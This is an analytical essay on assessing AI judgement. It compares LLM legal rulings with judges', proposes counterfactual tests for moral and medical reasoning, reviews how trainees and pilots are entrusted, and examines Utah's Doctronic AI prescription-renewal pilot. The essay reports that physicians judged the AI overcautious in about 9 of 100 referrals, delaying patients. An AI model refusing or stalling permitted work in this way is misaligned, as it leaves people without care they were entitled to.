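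The researchers tried hard to make the model behave more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good works and then dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it upheld the conviction with a more worldly explanation.

Most of the other models they tested also decided more like students than judges. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both, and GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges. In the first version of the paper, Posner and Saran (2025) called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

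Eric Posner thinks the resemblance to students counts against the machines. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. His argument depends on abilities going together in machines as they do in people. A student who rules rigidly probably also lacks experience of clients, trials and the effects of a bad ruling, which is a good reason not to make students judges. GPT-4o may lack that experience too, but its agreement with students on one appeal doesn't show it.

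The comparison with the judges is also weak. Each version had only about eight judges on average, they had just an hour, and three wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions. The judges even upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal. GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment and precedents were too long for it.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law sets no limit. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state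 where both people lived.

GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment reached it 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, but its pattern of answers was nothing like the judges'. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so it seems to have applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's rule. A regulator who saw only the 50% score would have thought the model was guessing.

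Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 could have been reciting answers from its training data. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down the state's limit in 2019, after the original experiment, but the model applied the older law given in the materials. It couldn't complete a passage from the real judgment. When asked which study the materials came from, it several times confidently named the wrong scholar. These checks don't rule out that the study was in the training data, but they make simple recitation unlikely.

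GPT-5's result does not establish that it is a much better judge than the human judges. Some of the judges did misread the facts. But they applied the Kansas limit in only 31% of cases when the law, as the designers understood it, required it in 46%, which suggests that many thought the limit unjust to the passenger. The South Dakota standard may even have allowed them not to apply it, since it tells courts to weigh several connections, including the place of the injury. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that every departure was an error.

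Neither experiment includes a case in which nearly everyone agrees that the usual rule should not be applied. So a perfect score is good evidence that a model can find a rule and apply it consistently, which is a large part of judging, but no evidence that it would set the rule aside when an heir has murdered the testator, as in *Riggs v. Palmer*.

### The right answer for the right reason

Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A statement from UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, uses the example of allocating organs for transplant. The paper argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will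 go on performing well at scale, because no test can cover every case.

Suppose a model has to choose which of two patients should get a liver transplant, and it picks the one who will die sooner without one. It could have reached the same answer because that patient's need was more urgent, because that patient was listed first, or because that patient's notes sounded more like those of a deserving patient in its training data.

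Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. In the liver case, a confirmatory test could swap the two patients' prognoses and change nothing else, and the machine's choice should then switch. An adversarial test could reverse the order of the patients, or add a moving story about the less urgent patient's garden, and the choice should stay the same. If the choice changes with the order or the story, the first answer was right by luck.

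Asking the model for its reasons is a weaker test. Physicians in the 2023 licensing study judged that ChatGPT's explanations agreed with its answers 94.6% of the time, but an explanation can agree with an answer without being the reasoning that produced it. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores a model's reasoning as well as its verdict, using intermediate text that it describes as only partially transparent. People's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced them. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and only changing the defendant's biography revealed that it had affected their decisions.

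Noticing the relevant consideration is harder to test than weighing it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most moral tests use ready-made dilemmas that point out the moral features. They found that leading models generally reasoned better than ordinary people on such dilemmas, but several of the models did worse than people when the important features were hidden among irrelevant details. The second test comes closer than most examinations to measuring sensitivity to context.

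Those models are also more than a year old, and opinion has changed since. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that they now appear to perceive what is morally at stake. That may be true in the conversations the argument rests on, but a user who brings up a dilemma has usually already noticed what is at stake.

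### Changing one fact

An examiner can test a machine's judgement much more thoroughly than a person's. A nurse who hears nearly the same case twice will recognise it, but a model can be given thousands of versions, each in a new session with no memory of the others. The examiner can then see which facts the model's decisions depend on.

An examiner describes a man of 45 who hit his head on a cupboard door an hour ago. He has a small lump but hasn't blacked out or vomited, remembers everything and feels well. He takes no medicines, and his wife is with him. The sensible advice is to stay at home and watch for a list of danger signs. The examiner then changes the case.

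| Change | What the advice should be | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| He takes apixaban, which slows blood clotting | Go to hospital for assessment | The model missed the risk of bleeding in the skull |
| He takes vitamin D instead | Stay at home, as before | The model reacts to any mention of medicine |
| He takes apixaban, but his wife says he is making a fuss | Still go to hospital | Reassurance from a relative outweighs the drug |
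| His wife isn't sure what his tablets are | Find out before deciding | The model fills in missing facts by guessing |

The examiner should mark the answers in pairs, giving a mark only when both are right. A model that sends everyone to hospital gets only the apixaban case right, and one that tells everyone to stay at home gets only the original right. Each scores 50% with separate marking but zero with paired marking. Paired marking also exposes GPT-4.1's behaviour in the car accident case.

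The third row is based on a real weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, and found that in more than half of clear emergencies it advised being seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They also found that its advice in borderline cases shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care, as *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports.

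If the advice would have shifted in 10% of cases anyway, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 11.7 raises the odds to 1.3, a probability of about 57%. The researchers' uncertainty range for the multiplier, 3.7 to 36.6, puts that probability between 29% and 80%. Doctors may also listen too much to a confident relative, but nobody could measure the habit this precisely in one doctor.

Thousands of answers provide less information than their number suggests, however, because versions of the same case resemble each other. Suppose an examiner writes 100 cases with 20 versions of each, for 2,000 answers. If the correlation between a model's results on two versions of one case is 0.5, the effective number of independent answers is 2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 190. Adding versions of a case about a bump on the head shows more about how the model handles that injury, but the examiner has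 to write more cases to learn whether it can handle chest pain.

Somebody also has to decide which facts ought to matter. That is easy for apixaban and vitamin D, but harder for the fact that the man lives alone. Nobody would be there to notice if he became confused, and two good nurses might disagree about whether that justifies a night in hospital. For changes like this, the examiner can record what a panel of nurses would do and how much they disagree, but cannot fairly mark a model wrong for giving the minority's answer.

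The table also makes the task easier by putting the drug in a description only a few lines long. A harder version would mention the apixaban only in a two-year-old letter among 60 pages of notes and leave it out of the current medication list. A good nurse might ask whether the patient still takes it. The examiner could move the letter, lengthen the notes and repeat the test until the model started to miss the drug, then restrict the model's scope of practice to records shorter than the ones where it began to fail.

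## Supervised practice and the decision to let a trainee act alone

A supervisor on a hospital ward watches a trainee deal with whoever comes in, for months, on good days and bad ones, whereas in an examination the examiner chooses the cases and the candidate knows that someone is marking. Over time the supervisor lets the trainee do tasks with less supervision, and eventually stops checking. Medical educators call each of these steps an entrustment decision. Doctors, nurses and pilots reach their licences through a series of such decisions. The authority that issues the licence has usually never met the candidate, so it takes the supervisors' trust as evidence of judgement.

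### Five levels of supervision

Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education in Utrecht, proposed in 2005 that training programmes organise these decisions around "entrustable professional activities", units of work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a programme can hand over once the trainee has shown that they can do them unsupervised. Ten Cate and Taylor add in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* that the work must not need checking again. A student nurse who takes and records a temperature with no double check is therefore doing a very small entrustable professional activity, but a medical student whose diagnosis a supervisor always reviews before anyone acts on it is not.

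Medical educators divide a doctor's work into separate activities because a medical licence covers far more than any one supervisor could vouch for. The trainee moves through five levels for each activity.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Where the supervisor is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Doing the task |
| 2 | Do the task | In the room |
| 3 | Do the task | Outside the room but quickly available |
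| 4 | Do the task unsupervised | At a distance |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | No longer needed for this task |

The move from level 2 to level 3 matters most for evidence, because the supervisor is no longer in the room to see mistakes as they happen and mostly learns what the trainee chooses to report.

Some decisions to let a trainee act alone are casual. A supervisor might tell a trainee to admit a patient and say they'll review the case together in the morning. According to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017), supervisors often make such decisions implicitly and are often guided by the needs of the service. A trainee who sees patients alone on a busy night may have earned the supervisor's trust, or the supervisor may have had other patients waiting.

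A formal decision to let a trainee do a task alone from then on needs more evidence. For most of the smaller activities in Utrecht's medical course, a student needs two observations and two discussions, all recent and satisfactory. In a discussion, the supervisor asks about risks and unusual patients. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" That question is a small, direct test of judgement in a system that otherwise relies on indirect evidence.

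Permission to act alone may not carry over to a new workplace. An obstetric trainee whom a general hospital trusts with complex births may need supervision again after moving to a referral hospital, where nearly all births are complex. Ten Cate and Taylor also recommend that the permission expire after a set period, and that anyone who hasn't practised the activity in that time either give it up or return to supervision.

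### What supervisors look for

For *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues spent 216 hours observing 88 members of hospital teaching teams. They then used video scenes in 36 long interviews to find out how supervisors decide which trainees to trust. Supervisors considered a trainee's knowledge and skill, awareness of their own limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness.

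A single phone call can reveal all four. A trainee rings at 3 a.m. about a patient whose potassium is dangerously high. She knows it can stop the heart, and says she has never treated it alone. She has looked up yesterday's result, and admits she forgot to order a heart tracing. A written examination would probably have tested only whether she knew that high potassium can stop the heart.

Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, reviewed ten studies of this kind and identified five qualities. Four (capability, humility, reliability and integrity) expand on Kennedy's list. The fifth is agency, which includes spotting problems early and reporting a mistake before anyone asks. The match with Kennedy's list supports it less than it seems to, because her study was one of the ten and her framework influenced how they organised the results.

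Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) say in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* that humility matters more for a trainee than in most relationships of trust. A supervisor can often step in only if the trainee calls. Gin and colleagues also distinguish trust based on credentials, on a first impression, and on accumulated experience of the person. Only trust based on experience gives a licensing authority much new information.

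Supervisors don't always wait for that experience. Ten Cate and Chen found that they also go by reputation, colleagues' opinions, the trainee's level of training and even the trainee's confidence, which Kahneman and Klein found to be a poor guide. Kennedy's group found that supervisors rely on how trainees talk. This is reasonable with people, because a medical student learns to present a case clearly while learning to examine patients, so a muddled account suggests that the examination was poor. A language model can give a clear account of a patient nobody has examined, so a supervisor who judged it by how it talks would trust it far too soon.

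### Pilots, nurses and judges

A flight instructor likewise decides when a student is ready to fly alone. Before a first solo flight in a single-engine aeroplane, *Solo requirements for student pilots*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires training in 15 manoeuvres and procedures, plus a knowledge test that the instructor gives and reviews with the student. It sets no pass mark for the flying, but the student must show "satisfactory proficiency and safety, as judged by an authorized instructor". The instructor's endorsement covers one make and model of aircraft and must be renewed by an instructor every 90 days.

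The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight instructor limitations and qualifications* allows an instructor to endorse a student for solo flight only if the instructor has trained the student personally and concluded that the student can fly safely "under known circumstances". The instructor can add limits, such as a maximum crosswind. The endorsement therefore covers only limited conditions, such as a calm morning at a familiar airfield, and the student takes the practical test later. The same regulation forbids instructors to endorse themselves.

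British nursing divides the decision among a practice supervisor, a practice assessor and an academic assessor, under the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Standards for supervision and assessment*. The supervisor works with the student on placement and can be any registered health or social care professional, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *Standards for student supervision and assessment*. The practice assessor confirms that the student is proficient, using the supervisors' reports, and works with the academic assessor to recommend whether the student should progress. *Assessment in practice*, a guide for one nursing programme, adds that the same academic assessor can't serve in two consecutive stages, so one tutor's favouritism can't get a student through the whole course.

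Judges get much less supervision. Most salaried posts in England and Wales require candidates to have already sat as judges, usually part-time, to ensure that they have been tested, according to the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Previous Judicial Experience*. Part-time judges keep their legal practices, generally sit at least 30 days a year and may get less complex or serious cases, according to the commission's *Ways of working*. But they normally decide those cases alone, which amounts to starting at level 4 with easier work. The commission sometimes waives the requirement for judicial experience. It recruited for 36 full-time employment judge posts from candidates who needed experience of employment law but not of judging, according to *Could you become a Salaried Employment Judge?*

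Germany appoints many judges on probation soon after they finish their legal training. Under the German Judiciary Act, a judge needs at least three years' service before a lifetime appointment, and the state must normally decide within five. In the first two years, the authorities can dismiss a probationary judge at six-month intervals. In the third and fourth years, they need a stronger reason, such as unsuitability for the office. A panel deciding a case may include at most one probationary judge, and probationary judges may not hear family cases in their first year.

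The years of probation give senior judges far more evidence than an interview does, but they also affect the decisions being assessed. A probationary judge is supposed to decide independently, but a court president writes the appraisals on which the judge's career depends. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has warned that probation can put judges under pressure to decide cases in a particular way. A judge who has displeased no one in five years may therefore have shown good judgement or only caution.

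### How many observations are enough

A supervisor who watches a trainee once and gives a mark learns little about the trainee, because the mark also depends on the patient, the supervisor's standards and temporary conditions such as hunger. If the reliability of one rating is 0.25, only a quarter of the variation in marks comes from lasting differences between trainees.

If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), according to a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For twelve ratings at 0.25, that is 3 ÷ 3.75, or 0.80, about the same reliability as the situational judgement tests for trainee GPs. Four ratings give 0.57, and it takes 27 to reach 0.90.

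The formula works because chance errors cancel out when ratings are averaged. With a reliability of 0.25, error contributes three units of variation for every unit from real differences between trainees. Averaging twelve ratings leaves the real differences at one unit and cuts the error to 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. Real differences then make up 1 ÷ 1.25 of the total variation, a reliability of 0.80.

That calculation assumes that the errors in the ratings are independent. If one supervisor gives all twelve, some of the error repeats. Suppose one of the three units of error reflects how that supervisor reacts to particular trainees, such as by favouring cheerful ones. Averaging can't remove that unit, so the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2/12), or about 0.46. Even a thousand ratings from this supervisor would not raise it above 0.50. A hospital assessing a trainee should therefore get ratings from more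 people before collecting extra ratings from the same person.

According to *Entrustability Scales* (2016), supervisors also rate more consistently when they say how much supervision a trainee needs than when they use an abstract scale, because they already make that decision every day. Their answers are still imprecise, though. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, students trusted to work unsupervised nearly always had high skill ratings, but around 70% of the decisions fell at two middle levels, where trust and skill matched less well. Among students whose written notes still needed a complete double check, 41% were rated at or near "advanced" for skill. Their supervisors were either being cautious or had noticed something the skill rating left out.

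Programmes often reduce this decision to a quota of supervised procedures, which can be too low. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of trainees learning colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The rule of thumb was 140 procedures, but it took 500 before every trainee succeeded 90% of the time.

A quota can also change what people do. *Beyond the Numbers* (Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 trainee pharmacists in South Australia, who needed ten documented observations at level 3 for each core activity that applied to their work. Some described a "numbers game" in which meeting the count mattered more than finding difficult cases, and feedback dwindled once they had reached the level. This was a small group from one hospital service, but any trainee who needs a set number of signatures by a deadline has an incentive to choose straightforward patients.

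### Supervisors who pass weak trainees

More ratings can't correct an error that all the supervisors share, and the best-known error of this kind is passing weak trainees out of kindness. In 2003 Kathleen Duffy interviewed 26 nursing mentors and 14 lecturers in Scotland about students whose competence was in doubt. Early in the course, mentors gave weak students the benefit of the doubt because the students still had time to improve. Near the end, failing them seemed cruel because they had come so far. Mentors also found it upsetting to fail someone they had worked beside for weeks, and many raised their concerns too late for the university to act.

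Later surveys suggest that mentors commonly pass students they have doubts about. Nursing Times asked nearly 2,000 mentors in 2010, and 37% said they had passed students despite concerns about their competence or attitude. Mentors who had done this may have been more likely to respond. Kath Hunt and colleagues (2012) avoided that problem by collecting results from English universities, where nursing students failed written work about five times as often as they failed practice. Some universities failed nobody in practice. Part of the gap may exist because weak students can fail an essay and leave before a mentor has to decide, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

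Nancy Dudek and colleagues (2005) found that supervising doctors in Canada also held back from failing trainees, because they lacked written evidence, expected an appeal and didn't know what help the trainee would get afterwards. Promotion therefore becomes the default, as ten Cate and Taylor put it, when there is too little evidence to withhold it. A licence is supposed to mean that somebody has found the trainee ready, and the public assumes it does, but some trainees are licensed because nobody could prove they weren't ready.

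The three nursing roles replaced a system in which one mentor both supported and judged the student. Duffy and Gillies's *Supervision and assessment* describes the change, which the regulator approved in 2018. Splitting the roles should make it easier to fail someone, since the assessor hasn't spent six weeks getting to know the student. But the assessor also sees less of the student's work, so the new system still depends on supervisors to pass on their doubts.

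### Whether the ratings predict anything

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, compared supervisors' views of each doctor, as given in the training programme's final ratings, with the doctor's score on the certification examination in internal medicine. The study covered 6,898 hospital doctors who finished training in the United States between 2016 and 2018, and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients, whose median age was 79.

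The examination predicted patients' outcomes better than the ratings did. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to be back in hospital within a week. Since 3.5% of all the patients died within seven days, the difference in deaths is roughly three in every thousand stays. The ratings predicted none of the outcomes. The death rate among patients of doctors with high overall ratings was 2.7% higher than among patients of doctors with low ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

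This weakens the case for treating a supervisor's opinion as the best available evidence, but it doesn't show that the opinion is worthless. The uncertainty range for high ratings ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Every doctor in the study had finished training, so the results show that programmes ranked their graduates badly, but not how patients would have fared with the trainees whom the programmes held back. Several of the researchers work for the board that runs the examination.

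Death rates are an imprecise measure of a doctor in any case. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025) attributes about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between physicians and 12% to differences between hospitals. Ratings are better at predicting how doctors behave towards patients. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (2025) found that trainees' ratings for professionalism and communication were associated with what patients thought of them in their first year of unsupervised work. That fits Han and colleagues' finding about complaints. Supervisors seem to assess a trainee's manner more reliably than the clinical decisions that affect whether patients survive.

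David Asch and colleagues (2009) compared obstetricians by where they had trained rather than by individual ratings. They analysed 4.9 million births in Florida and New York, delivered by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 programmes. Mothers had major complications in 13.6% of births delivered by doctors from the worst fifth of programmes and 10.3% of those delivered by doctors from the best fifth, a difference of about one in every 30 births. Adjusting for licensing examination scores hardly changed the ranking of programmes.

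So the researchers learned something from an obstetrician's training programme that they could not learn from the examination. Good programmes may train people better or attract better people, and the study can't fully separate the two. A hospital choosing an obstetrician can use the information either way. The result may differ from Gray's because a written examination probably covers more of a hospital physician's work than of an obstetrician's surgical work.

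### Fifteen hundred hours

Counting a trainee's hours avoids the problem of lenient supervisors. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when it slowed too much and the controls began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Congress responded in 2010 with a law that led the FAA to require most airline first officers to have 1,500 flight hours, up from 250. Pilots with military training or certain degrees need fewer. But the rule would have let both pilots of flight 3407 fly, since the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer had 2,244. The captain's record contained a better warning. He had failed several flight tests and hadn't told the airline about all of them.

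Supporters of the rule, including the main pilots' union, point out that after the Colgan crash, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington. But the rule only took effect in 2013, more than four years into that period, and the authorities also changed stall training, rest rules and the sharing of pilots' records over the same period. European airlines can hire first officers with around 200 hours, and their safety record is comparable.

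The FAA's own analysis of the rule found no measurable link between the 1,500 hours and accidents. Guy Smith, Elizabeth Bjerke and colleagues later compared pilots hired by regional airlines before and after the law. The later recruits had more hours but needed more extra training, and more of them failed to finish it. Airlines were short of pilots by then and may have accepted weaker applicants. Several of the researchers also worked at universities that train pilots and would benefit from a lower requirement. Still, a thousand hours of towing banners in good weather gives a pilot little practice for airline flying.

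Experience does matter. In a study of 6.7 million births, summarised in NEJM Clinician, the risk of a complication was 15% in an obstetrician's first year after training and fell after that. But it is hard to set a required number of hours, because improvement doesn't stop at any particular hour and the log doesn't record what happened in those hours.

The US Code of Federal Regulations lets pilots of the Robinson R-22, a small helicopter, substitute a short period of focused, supervised training for much longer flying experience. To act as pilot in command, a pilot can either log 200 hours in helicopters, 50 of them in the R-22, or take ten hours of training in the R-22, including practice in landing without engine power, and get an instructor's endorsement.

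### When a supervisor's trust is good evidence

Supervision works best when the trainee asks for help. One clinician told Kennedy's group that he trusted a trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks". When a trainee like that is silent, the supervisor can assume that things are probably going well, but can't assume this about a trainee who never asks.

Supervised trials that copy this pattern for machines could exactly measure the habit of asking for help. Suppose a machine has to record a provisional answer even when it asks for help. In 1,000 cases it asks 80 times, and 30 of those provisional answers are wrong. It also gives 10 wrong answers without asking. The 50 unnecessary requests would matter little. A supervisor outside the room would have missed the 10 errors made without a request, and the decision to move the machine from level 2 to level 3 should depend on them.

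Mistakes also have to become visible, and judges' mistakes often don't. Obstetric complications appear within days, yet Asch needed 16 years of records to link them to training programmes. A machine can log everything it does, and if every copy runs the same software, a hospital can pool observations from all of them. That would supply the many ratings needed under the Spearman-Brown formula, provided that someone reads the logs and different people do the rating.

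A signature is more informative when the signer can face consequences for it. Flying's *Respect the Limitations of the Solo* warns that if a student on a solo flight breaks a rule or has an accident, the instructor who signed will hear about it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one way for instructors to keep their privileges current is to endorse at least five applicants for practical tests in two years, with at least 80% passing first time. An instructor who relies on that route and endorses only five applicants will not qualify if two of them fail. Duffy's mentors had the opposite incentive, because failing a student brought them paperwork and tears, and they would never hear about any consequences of passing one.

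A company that supervises its own machine has even more reason to sign off than those mentors did, because it can't sell the machine until someone signs off. Aviation forbids instructors to endorse themselves, and a regulator could similarly forbid developers to certify their own machines.

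## Supervised trials of machines in medicine and on the road

In January 2026 Utah allowed Doctronic, a company with an online health assistant, to use its AI to renew prescriptions for people in the state, under supervision something like a doctor's probation. At first a licensed physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the checks go well, physicians will review renewals only afterwards, and later only a sample of them.

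Hospitals withdraw supervision from trainees in much the same order. A trainee who has coped for a year will usually cope the next year, because they are the same person with more practice. A year of good performance by a machine is harder to interpret, because an update can replace the software overnight and the software may learn nothing between updates.

### What Doctronic may do

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed people, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited trial. The terms of Doctronic's trial are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state promises only not to penalise Doctronic for lacking a licence while the company keeps to the terms, and it doesn't license the machine. Federal law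 still applies, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

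Suppose a woman has run out of refills for her blood pressure tablets. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks her whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has new symptoms or allergies. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The machine should pass the patient's case to a physician if the records show a newer prescription, if her answers conflict, or if the drug might be causing a symptom. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. The trial therefore depends on the machine referring the right cases, much as supervisors look for trainees who know when to ask for help.

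Accounts differ on how many cases physicians must check in advance. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians must check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also gives 250 per class. The signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the renewal has gone out, and then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

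The difference matters because the drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 cases in each would mean at least 2,250. The 250 patients under the agreement average little more than one per drug, and most of them will be on the most common drugs. A rarely used drug could reach the second phase without a physician having checked a single renewal.

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah was stricter with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A newer trial lets software from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams, choosing from treatments that people have approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial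 Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of that trial.

| Trial | Physician checks first | Physician checks every case afterwards | Physician checks a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of 191 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion: psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
| Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | A stage of 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly |

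### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026 it recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, the board argued that renewing a prescription is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that a patient who keeps getting the same drug without such a review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

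The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still checking every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have approved such a letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter at a public meeting in May, although two of the members present had chosen not to sign it.

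The state's reply is good for the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later ones. In those phases physicians check only afterwards, so a patient may have taken the wrong drug for days before anyone reads the file.

The state's own analysis supports the critics on one point. The Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood test results or a new diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It still advises against requiring access to the full health record, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video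 appointment.

The memo fairly points out, in defence of this choice, that pharmacists and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has. Its claim that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring is less convincing, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo itself cites as one for which kidney tests are relevant. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner.

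In June the board met the AI office and outside experts to discuss a working group, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the office's director later told Fierce Healthcare that they had set one up. That same month, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, so it had produced evidence only about an AI with a doctor checking its work. *Utah's AI physician experiment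 expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's trials on 9 October. The agreement's first year ended later that month, and its terms allow one extension of up to 12 months.

### How much agreement with doctors is worth

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which come to roughly the following for every 100 requests.

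| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6, wanting more information first |
| Passed the case to a physician (28) | 19 | 9, calling the AI overcautious |

In nine of the disagreements, the patient waited for a doctor they may not have needed. In the other six, the patient might have received a drug before anyone had seen, for example, a laboratory result that the physician thought necessary. Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published risk scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate".

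Physicians and the AI agreed on about 85 of the 100 requests. If "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, a program that approved every request would have agreed with the physicians on about 75, so the AI did better than that program on only about ten requests.

When the AI recommended renewal, the first physician to review the case agreed 91% of the time. If that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting these second reviews, at least one physician thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Both figures are cited and correct, but 91% is the better measure of how often a doctor agrees with the AI.

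The second opinion could only raise the score, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Both physicians objected to 3% of cases. If the second had reviewed every case and also objected to 9%, at least one of them would have objected to 9 + 9 − 3, or 15%. Requiring both physicians to approve each renewal would then have given an agreement rate of 85% instead of 97%. Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% mark at any of these rates.

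An agreement rate also means little without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. A rate of 91% would be a poor result for the AI if two doctors reading the same files agreed 99% of the time, but similar to another doctor's if they agreed 88% of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

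That is encouraging, but the doctors' agreement may not be evidence of much skill either, because people often agree by chance when nearly every answer is yes. In the hypothetical second review, the two physicians would both approve 85% of cases and both object to 3%, so they would agree on 88%. Two physicians who each objected to a random 9% of cases, without reading any, would agree on 84% (0.91² + 0.09²).

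The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask a man on a blood thinner whether he had fallen recently, the physician would see no fall in the record and would probably approve the renewal. The state has started an independent evaluation, which addresses the physicians' ties to the company. To check whether the AI misses important facts, evaluators could have actors play patients whose renewals should be refused for a reason they don't volunteer, and count how often the AI finds it.

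### What 250 cases can rule out

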